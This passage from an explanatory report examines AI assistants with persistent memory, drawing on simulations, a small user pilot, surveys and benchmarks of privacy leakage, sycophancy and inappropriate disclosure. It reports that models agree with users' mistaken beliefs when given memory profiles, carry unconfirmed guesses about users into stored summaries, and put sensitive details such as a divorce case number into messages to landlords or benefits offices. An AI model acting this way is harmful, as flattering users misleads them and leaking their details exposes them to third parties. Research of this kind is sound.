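Users left most of the other errors alone. About 65 per cent of the errors that users neither corrected nor refused to discuss went into the next summary as fact, although the instructions for writing summaries said to leave out the assistant's assumptions. The model guessed the same wrong value again at the next checkpoint in 46 per cent of cases. Such errors appeared in only about 3 per cent of replies, and memory reduced the overall share of replies with false presuppositions from 7.9 to 4.8 per cent, because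 an assistant that knows more makes fewer bad guesses. But a bad guess that gets into a summary can stay there, and somebody may later act on it.

The researchers also studied refusal using a filter, a second model that checked each of the simulated user's messages and made the user rewrite any that stated or confirmed an attribute. With this filter, users declined to discuss attributes more often, but the rate differed between groups. Users without health insurance refused to discuss insurance in 21 per cent of their reactions to a mention of it, compared with 7 per cent for those with insurance. For citizenship, the rates were 24 per cent for non-citizens and 5 per cent for everyone else.

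A refusal is therefore evidence that somebody is uninsured. Uninsured users were three times as likely to refuse, so a refusal should triple the odds. If one person in ten lacks insurance, the odds are 1 to 9 before a refusal and 3 to 9 afterwards, which raises the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. The assistant's guesses also shifted towards "uninsured" after a refusal. This led it to identify more uninsured users correctly (41 per cent instead of 27) but also to misjudge more insured users (it was right about 71 per cent of them instead of 90).

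These figures are associations, because the simulated users chose when to refuse, and they reflect a language model's idea of what is sensitive. People do seem to draw similar conclusions when someone withholds information. In the seven experiments of *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), observers judged people who withheld personal information more harshly than even those who admitted to questionable behaviour. The people who withheld it did not expect to be judged this way.

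Leakage remains higher with memory even when users are consistently silent about an attribute. With the filter on, users almost never stated an attribute outright, and leakage was lower both with and without memory. But it was still 5 or 6 points higher with memory for all four models. When the assistant mentioned remembered details, users gave clues instead of stating the attribute, and guesses by the assistant that users didn't correct revealed some of the remaining information.

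### Where to interrupt the loop

Kaneko and colleagues tested remedies at three points: what the user sends, what the assistant stores, and what the assistant writes. They used Qwen3.8-27B and V4-Flash for these tests. Another model rated how helpful each reply was and how coherent it was with what the user had said before, both from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence | Replies with a mention |
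|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 31% |
| Memory on | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 54% |
| User never states an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 | 44% |
| User never gives even a clue | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Software anonymises the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 35% |
| Software anonymises the summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39% |
| Assistant told not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 | 12% |

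The two versions in which the user holds back are idealised, because no real person rewrites a message up to nine times to get it past a checker. They show what would happen if users were perfectly discreet. Users who never gave even a clue had the lowest leakage in the table, but their assistant's replies were no better than those of an assistant with no memory.

Anonymising software does part of this work automatically. One step identifies what a text reveals, a second rewrites the text to remove it, and the process repeats. If the software processes Owen's message before the assistant sees it, "the ward's rota" might become "the schedule". Anonymising messages at this stage lowered leakage to 49 per cent but lost nearly all the gain in coherence. Anonymising only the stored summaries kept most of the gain in helpfulness, because the assistant could still read the full message when it arrived.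 But coherence dropped from 4.5 to 3.5, because the assistant couldn't later follow up on details the software had deleted.

The last remedy added a paragraph to the assistant's instructions. The assistant could use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred, but was not to state, presuppose or ask about any of the listed attributes unless the user raised them in the current conversation. Mentions fell to 12 per cent of replies, below the level without memory, and leakage fell to the no-memory level. Helpfulness did not fall, and coherence fell only to 4.2.

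Kaneko and colleagues conclude that the reply is the best place to intervene, and their evidence for this is good if the goal is to stop the loop. The result also held when Mistral Small 4, a model from another company, played the users, and with two other kinds of memory. One kept an updated list of facts, and the other fetched only the five earlier summaries most similar to the user's message. Memory raised leakage by about 10 points with the list but by only 3 to 6 with the search, probably because the assistant saw less of the user's past at once. In each case, the instruction brought leakage back to within about two points of the no-memory level.

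The claim that the instruction barely reduces quality is weaker. The model that rated helpfulness was given only the current conversation and was told to ignore whether a reply suited circumstances the user hadn't stated that day. Its ratings therefore couldn't reflect the main loss, which was the assistant's use of certain remembered details. Disability is on the list of forbidden attributes, so in June Ruth's assistant could not have steered her towards venues with equipment for hearing aids unless she mentioned her hearing again. The coherence rating did take past conversations into account, and it fell slightly.

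Even with the instruction, leakage was 53 per cent, higher than with either kind of anonymisation, because the instruction prevents only the disclosures that users make in response to the assistant mentioning remembered details. Anyone worried about theft of the record, or about what a company might infer from it, would have reason to prefer anonymisation despite its drawback.

### Simulated users and eight real ones

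A language model playing a person may not react as people do when an assistant mentions a remembered detail. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing customers of an airline or a shop with the same assistant and tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and tended to change course quietly instead of objecting when the assistant made a mistake.

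These faults would distort the results of Kaneko and colleagues in different directions. Overly cooperative users will confirm too many mentions, which exaggerates the loop, and users who don't object to mistakes will make errors look more persistent than they are. But users who give complete information at the start leave less for later mentions to draw out, which would make the difference between the two settings look smaller. We can't tell from the simulations alone which distortion is larger.

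Unlike a real person, a simulated user also can't leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticises the same customer-service test because the simulated customer's willingness to continue is fixed in advance. In Kaneko and colleagues' study, every user came back for all 80 sessions, whatever the assistant had brought up. A real person who found a remark about her citizenship unsettling might switch memory off or stop using the product. The researchers also ruled out requests that involved a move, a new job or a divorce, so the record never went out of date and nobody had to explain what had changed.

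The 24 attributes are all facts that a census could collect, rather than fears, secrets or opinions, so the study measures a kind of breadth and captures little emotional depth. It could detect that Ruth has a disability, but not that she is frightened of losing her job.

The researchers tested the effect on real people in a pilot with eight adults. Each had 30 conversations with V4-Flash about their own lives. The researchers switched memory on or off every five sessions, starting with it on for half of the participants. Participants knew that the assistant's access to earlier conversations would vary, but not when. The researchers tracked eight attributes (age, sex, state of residence, place of birth, income, education, occupation and marital status) and asked participants not to state any of them directly.

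By the end, the model could correctly infer between three and six of the eight attributes for each participant. For all eight participants, more attributes first became inferable while memory was on than while it was off, with totals of 31 and 7. If memory made no difference, each participant would be equally likely to have the higher count with memory on or off, and the probability of all eight having it with memory on would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.004.

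So chance is an unlikely explanation, but eight people are too few to estimate how large the effect would be for the public. The researchers had shown them the list of attributes and told them not to state any, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users. The list also left out the most sensitive subjects.

The pilot helps with the worry about cooperative simulated users. Two people labelled every mention in the participants' conversations and how the participant responded. Participants confirmed 11 per cent of the mentions made with memory on, while simulated users under a comparable restriction confirmed 2 per cent. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software forced simulated users to rewrite any message that broke the rule, while participants were only asked to follow it. Still, both groups usually left the mention uncorrected (80 per cent for participants and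 89 per cent for simulated users), which is the reaction the loop most depends on.

### Confirming is not confiding

The pilot also suggests that the assistant obtained more confirmations with memory on because it gave people more to react to. With memory on, it made 214 mentions, and participants confirmed 11 per cent of them, or roughly 24. With memory off, it made 54 mentions, based on the current conversation or on guesses, and participants confirmed 10 per cent, or roughly 5. If being remembered had made people feel closer to the assistant or readier to trust it, we might expect them to have confirmed a larger share with memory on, but the share hardly changed.

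Presupposition differs from both reciprocity and responsiveness, since Owen only needs to want a dental appointment to mention the ward's rota, without feeling indebted to the assistant or understood by it. Presupposition relies on ordinary habits of conversation, such as not quibbling over side issues and helping the other party get the details right, and these work just as well with a cold assistant as with a warm one.

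The explanations also predict different disclosures. Someone who feels close to a listener should start to volunteer more private things, and things on other subjects. Presupposition should produce more detail about whatever the assistant has just mentioned. The simulations clearly fit presupposition better, since confirmations rose and unprompted disclosures hardly did. This should not count as evidence against reciprocity or responsiveness in people, because a language model playing a census respondent has no loneliness to relieve and the researchers did not measure feelings.

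The pilot only partly supports the idea that people don't notice they are disclosing something when they confirm a detail, because confirming doesn't feel like confiding. For seven of the eight participants, the model correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't recall stating. But only nine of the 34 attributes the model had right at the end were of this kind. Participants remembered telling the assistant the other 25, even though the researchers had asked them not to.

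## Do people weigh the privacy costs before they share?

Owen may have mentioned that he worked on a ward without deciding to. Or he may have judged, quickly and sensibly, that getting good advice about his appointment was worth revealing a fact about his job. Much privacy research starts from the second possibility and treats disclosure as a trade, in which people give up some privacy to get something they want.

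### The privacy calculus

Laufer and Wolfe introduced the idea in 1977 as a "calculus of behavior". As *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) recounts, they thought that people judge a disclosure by its future consequences, good and bad. Later researchers turned this into the privacy calculus, a rule that people disclose something when they expect the benefits to exceed the risks. In symbols, a person shares a detail *x* if

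*B*(*x*) > *R*(*x*), where *R*(*x*) = (chance of harm) × (size of harm)

Here *B* is the expected benefit and *R* is the expected risk. Both are the person's own estimates, so people can follow the rule and still choose badly if they misjudge the chance of harm.

Trust can change how people weigh privacy costs even when the information they would disclose stays the same. Culnan and Armstrong (1999), in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*, studied whether customers would let companies build profiles of them. When a company explicitly told customers that it followed fair information practices, those who agreed to profiling were no less worried about privacy than those who refused. Dinev and Hart (2006) tested a fuller version of the privacy calculus on 369 people in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*. People who worried more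 about privacy were less willing to give personal information online, but trust in the internet and interest in what it offered could together outweigh the perceived risk. The survey measured what people intended to do, which is easier to keep consistent with their worries than what they actually do.

People also seem to judge each exchange separately. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* studied purchases from an unfamiliar online shop and found that offering people money could make them disclose less if the shop asked for information of little relevance to the purchase. Irrelevant questions are a useful warning, but people seldom get that warning from an assistant with memory, because it usually brings up details that are relevant to the request, such as Ruth's ear when she was choosing a restaurant.

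### Testing the calculus

*The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020) describes three views of how people decide. On the first, they weigh benefits and risks rationally. On the second, they try to but make systematic mistakes, such as giving too much weight to immediate benefits. On the third, they don't consider the risks.

There is fairly good evidence that people do some weighing. *Digital natives aren’t concerned much about privacy, or are they?* cites a review by Gerber, Gerber and Volkamer, which found that the privacy calculus, the weighing of benefits against risks, is among the best predictors of both intended and actual disclosure. It also cites work by Kehr and colleagues, in which people's feelings at the time affected their estimates of risk, often without their noticing. A person who weighs benefits against risks can therefore still be swayed by a friendly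 manner.

A newer meta-analysis seems to give the theory much less support. *Risky online self-disclosure in adolescents* (Sun, Ghazali and Abdul, 2026) pooled 13 studies of 41,521 young people who had shared things like revealing photographs on social media. Risky disclosure had an average correlation of 0.37 with factors classed as benefits and 0.11 with factors classed as costs, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

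However, these results are weak evidence about whether teenagers weigh benefits against risks, because the pooled figures don't measure what teenagers expected to gain or lose. The "benefits" were parental support, positive emotion and thrill-seeking, each from a single study. Their results ranged from −0.23 to 0.82, so the average is nearly meaningless, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.86. The "costs" included depression, anxiety, peer influence, age and gender. Sun and colleagues reasoned that anxious teenagers would be more sensitive to harm. If so, anxious teenagers should have disclosed less, but in a Czech study the more anxious ones disclosed more to strangers by video. Loneliness or a need for reassurance would explain that better than a calculation of risk.

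Sun and colleagues found that teenagers who disclosed riskier things had more bad experiences, such as cyberbullying (*r* = 0.20). The correlation can't show which came first, since bullied teenagers may also turn to strangers online for support.

### Two paradoxes

People often say they care about privacy and then give away personal information for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. It seems to show that people either don't mean what they say or don't think before they share.

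Stated concern and behaviour measure different things, so neither conclusion follows from the mismatch alone. Ruth might strongly agree in a survey that companies collect too much information about people, then ask her assistant about hearing aids that evening because she wants an answer before she sees the doctor. The survey covered only the privacy side of the calculus, in general terms, whereas her decision depended on both privacy and the benefit of an answer in a particular case. If she valued the answer enough, the calculus predicts that she would share despite her concern.

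This reply makes the calculus very hard to refute, because whatever people disclose, we can say afterwards that the benefit must have been large enough. A real test would have to measure, before people share, what they expect to gain and lose, and few studies do this.

Error also explains some of the mismatch. *PPM* (2016), a paper on predicting people's privacy choices on social networks, cites a study in which users' actual privacy settings matched what they expected only 37 per cent of the time. Many were sharing more than they thought, so they hadn't knowingly traded that privacy for anything.

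Awad and Krishnan described a related puzzle, the personalisation paradox, in 2006. They surveyed more than 400 online consumers and found that those who most wanted to see what companies knew about them were the least willing to let companies profile them. This is not very paradoxical, since someone worried about privacy has reason both to inspect a profile and to refuse one. The finding suggests that a page for inspecting an assistant's memory may appeal most to people who have already turned the memory off.

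### What users of assistants say

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, placing them above emails and below phone calls. Yet 47 per cent used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, 35 per cent for personal finances and about 27 per cent for mental health support. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement at 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

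At least 29 per cent of respondents must have both considered their chats sensitive and asked about health, because the two shares, 82 and 47 per cent, add up to 129. This overlap is not necessarily a paradox. Somebody can ask for health advice, such as how much protein lentils contain, without revealing anything private. And people who tell a doctor about a rash also consider it sensitive, which is partly why they tell a doctor and not a neighbour.

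The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this last point. In her theory, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. To describe a flow, we specify who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. Ruth's doctor may properly send her hearing test result to a specialist, but he would violate her privacy by sending it to the head of her school, even though only one more person would know.

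Tran and colleagues used the theory to write short scenarios in which somebody obtained the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied the recipient, the purpose and five other features, and each respondent rated how appropriate 30 scenarios were. The average rating was 37.6 out of 100. It fell by about 4 points when users weren't told about the collection, by 2 when identifying details stayed in, and by 1.4 when the chats weren't anonymised. Even when users consented to a hospital receiving their anonymised chats to improve their experience with AI, the estimated rating was about 41, still on the disapproving side.

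The recipient made no detectable difference, which is odd because the theory treats the recipient as so important. People rated sharing with a big technology company about the same as sharing with a hospital. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to sharing chats with anyone. Respondents may also have stopped reading closely after a dozen scenarios that differed by a few words.

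Every scenario involved conversations leaving ChatGPT, but memory mostly moves information from one conversation to another within the same product. A different part of the survey is more relevant to that. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to give chatbots access to various kinds of data, either for more personalised replies or for a subscription worth $200 a month:

| | For personalised replies | For the subscription |
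|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Data and apps on their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

So people who called their chats sensitive were, on average, willing to let a chatbot use them, but not their email. Contextual integrity would predict this, since users had already given the chats to the chatbot. But the question was hypothetical, and respondents may not have pictured an assistant that brings up an old confession in a new conversation.

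Even within one product, a detail can turn up in the wrong setting. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026), one man said he had valued a chatbot's sympathy when he asked how to handle grief after his father's death. He did not want the same sympathy when he needed a quick answer to something else. The chatbot had brought the death into that conversation, although nobody new had learned of it.

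Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. Nearly all considered the empathy simulated, and most thought a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. They still felt it understood them, and one reason they gave was that it remembered details they had told it. A woman who had lost her father described how a chatbot recalled their earlier talks and told her that her feelings made sense in light of them. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic.

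The participants were recalling past behaviour and were chosen because they had experienced empathy, so we can't tell how common the effect is. But the interviews suggest that recall could affect both sides of the calculus. It makes the conversation more rewarding and may also make the risk look smaller. One participant said that an empathetic chatbot makes you "let down your guard". A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect its users' data especially well. They inferred this from the chatbot's kind manner, without the explicit promise that Culnan and Armstrong's customers had from a company.

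### Judging one detail at a time

A person who uses the calculus compares the benefit of a detail with the risk of that detail. If an assistant forgets everything after each conversation, this is roughly the right comparison. With persistent memory it isn't, because the new detail joins a record. If *D* stands for everything already in the record, the risk that a new detail adds is

*R*(*D* and *x* together) − *R*(*D* alone)

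This can be much larger than *R*(*x*), the risk of the detail by itself. Suppose that Ruth types four things over eight months. Each brings her three points of benefit and, judged alone, carries one point of risk. The numbers are invented:

| What Ruth types | Benefit | Risk judged alone | Risk added to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: her left ear is useless in the hall | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| April: a worksheet with the school's name on it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
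| September: must teachers report a health problem? | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| October: how much notice must a teacher give? | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 13 |

The worksheet is harmless alone, but it links the bad ear to a particular workplace. Any teacher might ask the September question out of curiosity, but next to the first two entries, it suggests that someone at this school is hiding a hearing problem from her employer. By October the system could infer and record that Ruth is thinking of leaving because of her hearing, though she never typed that and may not have decided to leave.

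Ruth saw a gain of two points each time she shared a detail, so none of her choices looked foolish at the time. On these numbers, only the March and April details were worth sharing, and April's actual gain was one point. By the end, she had accepted 13 points of risk for 12 points of benefit.

A defender of memory could fairly object that benefits accumulate too. An assistant that knows about Ruth's ear could answer the October question by telling her what adjustments a school can make for a teacher with poor hearing, which might be worth far more than three points. The example therefore shows only that judging details one at a time can give the wrong answer, not that a detailed record does more harm than good. But Ruth can correct an underestimate of the benefits more easily than an underestimate of the risk. She sees the better advice as soon as it arrives, so she can learn that a fuller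 record helps her, but she gets no such feedback as the risk grows.

The risk also grows the longer the record is kept. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that it reaches somebody who would use it against Ruth, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. She was probably not thinking that far ahead when she asked for a shorter email in March.

Legal scholars recognised the danger of combining information well before AI assistants existed. Daniel Solove identified 16 kinds of privacy harm in 2006, and Harvard Magazine lists aggregation of information as one of them, separate from collection and disclosure. Some users also recognise the danger. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly young and well educated. One participant worried that fragments such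 as a school and a student ID could together identify a person. Another compared having a system make inferences about them to "running naked".

### Do users adapt?

Zhang and colleagues take a more optimistic view, describing their participants as active agents who continually weigh benefits against risks and protect themselves accordingly. Several participants kept ID numbers, bank details or unpublished research out of their chats. One erased details that needed to be anonymised and rejected the memory feature altogether. If people manage the risks this well, designers may not need to protect them from their own choices.

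However, the interviewers had asked about the advantages and disadvantages of memory and about privacy worries, so it is unsurprising that people discussed both sides. They may not consider both when they are using an assistant and want a question answered.

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), a larger survey of 267 American chatbot users, offers some further support for the optimistic view. Respondents were on average uncomfortable sharing personal data (2.18 out of 5). About 41 per cent said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and daily users were more likely to say so. People who had used chatbots for more than three years were also less comfortable sharing, as we would expect if experience makes people careful. But early users may always have been warier, and people who say they are likely to check their settings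 may not do so.

In the same survey, 95 per cent of respondents were reluctant to give a chatbot their credit card number and 70 per cent their medical information, but only 29 per cent felt that way about their income, 19 per cent about their religion and 11 per cent about their education. Withholding a few dangerous items protects people from fraud much better than it protects them from a detailed record. It is sensible if we consider each item alone, because a thief can use a card number immediately and can do little with the fact that someone has a degree. Together, however, ordinary facts like these make up a profile. The models in Kaneko and colleagues' simulations inferred income and education, among other attributes, and even a refusal to discuss something could give it away.

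To delete entries, people need to know what the record contains. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Another doubted that deleting a memory in the app would remove it from the company's database. According to protection motivation theory, described in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, people act against a threat only if they believe that the action will work and that they can carry it out. Under this theory, someone who doubts that deletion works is unlikely to try it, which could explain why a person can be very worried and still do nothing.

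Starting a new chat is the least reliable of these precautions, because persistent memory carries information from one chat to the next. Two participants believed a model remembered only within a single conversation. Someone who believes this might start a new chat before asking about a health problem and feel safe, although the assistant could still save the question. Zhang and colleagues count one participant's habit of starting new chats as a protective strategy, but this person did so because the model kept rewriting code to an old requirement. Another participant wanted something like a browser's incognito window. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI already offered such a mode, though using it meant losing personalisation.

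Most of Cao and colleagues' participants took no action to protect their privacy when talking to an empathic chatbot. A few avoided voice conversations because they found it easier to get carried away when speaking. This reduces accidental disclosure but doesn't limit what people deliberately type.

Taking no precautions can be reasonable. *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* notes that ignorance can be rational when finding out takes more effort than the disclosure is worth. *Disclosure decisions*, a 2026 study of what leads people to reveal information, warns that news of data breaches can make people too cautious, so that they withhold information they would benefit from sharing, for example with a doctor. Some of the people who took no precautions may have judged correctly that they had little to fear. To test this, researchers would have to show people their own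 records and then see whether they typed different things, which none of these interviews or surveys did.

Even users who understand the risk have few ways to limit what a system infers. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants was certain that a model could infer his profession from his questions. He could have prevented this only by not asking about his work, and work questions are a large part of what people use assistants for.

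## When does a detailed record help the user, and when does it work against them?

Because people can do so little to keep their records small, how assistants and companies use those records matters a great deal. The same entry can help with one request and harm the user in another. The line about Ruth's left ear improves a restaurant recommendation, but it could seriously harm her if the assistant put it in a letter to her school.

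### Fewer explanations and better answers

The most obvious benefit of memory is that users don't have to repeat themselves. The disabled people in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* were glad not to have to explain their bodies again in every conversation, while a man using a version of CareCall without long-term memory had to keep telling it about the same leg pain. People who have a long illness and few others to ask about it also seem to value continuity for its own sake. However, the CareCall study measured what people told the chatbot, not whether they became healthier or less lonely, so we have little evidence that continuity does lasting good.

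There is better evidence that memory improves answers. In Kaneko and colleagues' simulations, it made replies clearly more helpful. *PersistBench*, by Pulipaka and colleagues, includes 100 tests in which a good answer depends on something in the user's memory, usually several entries at once. If Ruth asks where to take her father for his birthday, for instance, the assistant might have to consider both her hearing and his dislike of spicy food. A model passed only if it used every relevant entry. The median failure rate across 18 models was 16.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2 per cent of the tests and Llama 4 Maverick failed 59 per cent, so the same record is much more useful with some models than with others.

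Memory can also correct a model's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that models got wrong without information about the user. If the user had given the right answer in an earlier conversation, the stored memory led the models to switch to it on 38 to 43 per cent of scientific and medical questions and 72 to 87 per cent of moral ones. A chemistry teacher like Ruth might well improve an assistant's answers to chemistry questions this way.

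Knowing something about a user may even make an assistant's advice less deferential. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 250 personal questions from Reddit, with or without a short description of an invented user's age, work and personality. With the description, the models offered more sympathy and hedged more, but they were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. If Ruth asked how to get out of staff meetings, an assistant that knew about her ear might suggest that the problem was the hall rather than the meetings.

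Kelley and Riedl found that personal information makes models challenge people more when giving advice. We would want this from a good adviser, but the study doesn't show that the challenges were right, because they assigned the personal descriptions at random and had another model judge the replies.

### Agreeing with the record

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Models do this even without memory, but a record gives them more of the user's statements to agree with.

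*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from real users. For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' chatbot for whatever they would normally ask an assistant, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on ten everyday quarrels, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

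They compared replies from models that knew nothing about the student with replies from models that had either the student's full two-week conversation or a memory profile distilled from it. For three of the models, the results were:

| | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
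| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The profile had a larger effect than the conversation it came from, even though it contained less information, so extra knowledge of the student can't explain the difference. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. However, GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context, and Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the full conversation but not with the profile.

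Bensal and colleagues found another reason a short memory can be worse than a complete one. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant that permanent hearing loss goes away if you rest your ears, and the assistant explains that it doesn't. A memory system that saves only facts about the user may store "User believes that resting the ears cures hearing loss" and drop the correction. Months later, a model that reads this entry will see her mistake but not the assistant's correction.

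To measure how memory affects sycophancy, the researchers generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked the model a related question. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any history but got wrong, in the user's favour, once it had some. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 per cent of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. The rate was 41.2 per cent when it instead had the entries that Mem0, a commercial memory service, had extracted from that conversation, and 34.3 and 18.1 per cent with two other services. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent.

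The researchers took the dilemmas from a collection that had left out controversial norms, so in these cases the model was abandoning an answer that most people would give. This weakens the objection that an assistant ought to respect a user's own moral views. Other comparisons support the researchers' explanation. With Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had criticised the user's view or supported it (42.1 and 43.7 per cent), as we would expect if the service ignored the assistant's side of the conversation. When the user admitted the mistake, the figure fell to 6.9 per cent. Storing some of what the assistant had said, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy.

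### Recall in the wrong place

The other 400 tests in *PersistBench* measure harm. In half of them, which test for sycophancy, the memory contains a belief, a self-image or a claim to expertise, and the user asks a question whose answer should not depend on it. The median failure rate was about 98 per cent. The rest test for what Pulipaka and colleagues call cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. The median there was 53 per cent. In one common failure, the model applied the user's attributes to somebody else. For example, if a user who has trouble hearing asks about a colleague's leaving party, the model might assume that the colleague has trouble hearing too.

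These rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet such failures. The researchers used a search program to select the combinations of memory and question on which models did worst. They also gave each model three attempts at each test and counted it as failed if any attempt went wrong. A model that fails 53 per cent of the tests could therefore be failing on as few as 18 per cent of its replies (53 divided by three). The failures do come from the memories, though, because randomly swapping in another user's memories cut leakage to between a half and a twelfth of its former level.

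The tests are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates for leakage (4 per cent) and sycophancy (59 per cent), but it missed useful memories more often than most of the newer commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro almost always found the useful memories but failed every test of sycophancy. Across all 18 models, how well a model used memories was only weakly related to how often it misused them, so it should be possible to build a model that uses memories well without misusing them.

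Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that let a model see only memories close in meaning to the question. A strict threshold cut leakage from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 to 14 per cent, but it raised failures on the useful-memory tests from 20 to 97 per cent because the model hardly ever saw a memory. Instructions to judge the relevance of each memory and never treat a user's opinions as facts gave a better balance.

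### The same message after a different past

A history of confiding can also change how a model interprets an ordinary remark. *Beyond Small Talk* tests this using Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation (TraDE). A language model played 42 invented people in conversations with four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Some conversations grew steadily more intimate, and others were intimate from the start. In another pair, both conversations ended with small talk, but only one had included anything deeper. The researchers then added the same message to the end of both conversations in a pair and compared the replies.

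The study made 832 comparisons, covering four models, 26 kinds of behaviour, messages at four depths and two pairs of histories. The replies differed significantly in 119 of them (14 per cent). They differed most often in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's framing, which changed in 18 of 32 comparisons.

In one example, the user said they were focusing on work and climbing. After a conversation that had deepened gradually, the model Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After a conversation that had been emotional throughout, it described the same plan as a "shield" against what the user was really feeling. Either reply could be the better one, because the first may miss that the user is avoiding a problem and the second may treat a hobby as a symptom. If Ruth has spent months telling her assistant how frightened she is of losing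 her job, it may no longer treat her choir practice as just a hobby.

A history of deep disclosure can make a model agree more or less, depending on its role. Kelley and Riedl found that models with personal information challenged people more as advisers but gave way more in debates. Over ten rounds, a model defending a position abandoned it significantly more often when its opponent drew on personal experience in every rebuttal than when the opponent used generic arguments.

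The amount of deep disclosure seems to matter more than the intimacy of any single confession. In *Beyond Small Talk*, changing only the intimacy of the deepest moment made a difference in at most 8 of 416 comparisons. Changing both the depth and the number of turns spent there made a difference in 85. Of 38 differences that appeared after an intimate stretch, 30 were also still detectable after four turns of small talk, though typically at little more than half their original size. One simulated user had mentioned panic attacks while working on a project. Several practical messages later, when the user needed to find the project's marking criteria, GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop and ask an adult for help if searching set off another attack.

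Some users would find that considerate, and others would wish the assistant had dropped the subject. Human supporters in a collection of real conversations adjusted more readily. One reassured a person who was anxious about a test, then simply asked for the score when the conversation turned to marks.

All of this happened within single conversations, where the model could read every word. An assistant with persistent memory may have only a summary of what the user confided last month. The summary could weaken the effect by leaving out the emotional detail, or strengthen it by describing the user only as they were at their lowest.

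### The wrong details for the wrong reader

When the assistant writes to someone else on the user's behalf, including a memory that doesn't belong there reveals personal information to that person. By the standard of contextual integrity, mentioning Ruth's hearing is appropriate in a letter to her doctor but not in one to her landlord.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models observe this distinction in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people, each with about 147 recorded attributes on subjects such as health, money, law and relationships. For each person they set about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. On average, about 7 attributes were necessary for a task and 84 were inappropriate. The prompt listed the memories in a format taken from ChatGPT, which included an instruction to consider them when replying.

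They scored each model in two ways. *Violation* is the share of attributes that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, with five attempts at every task. *Completeness* is the average share of necessary attributes that it included. Some of the results were:

| | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
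| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The models usually picked the right subject but the wrong details within it, although some errors were stranger. One message to a benefits office included the user's divorce case number, another to a landlord included a suspended nursing licence, and a description of symptoms for an emergency room included a withheld bonus.

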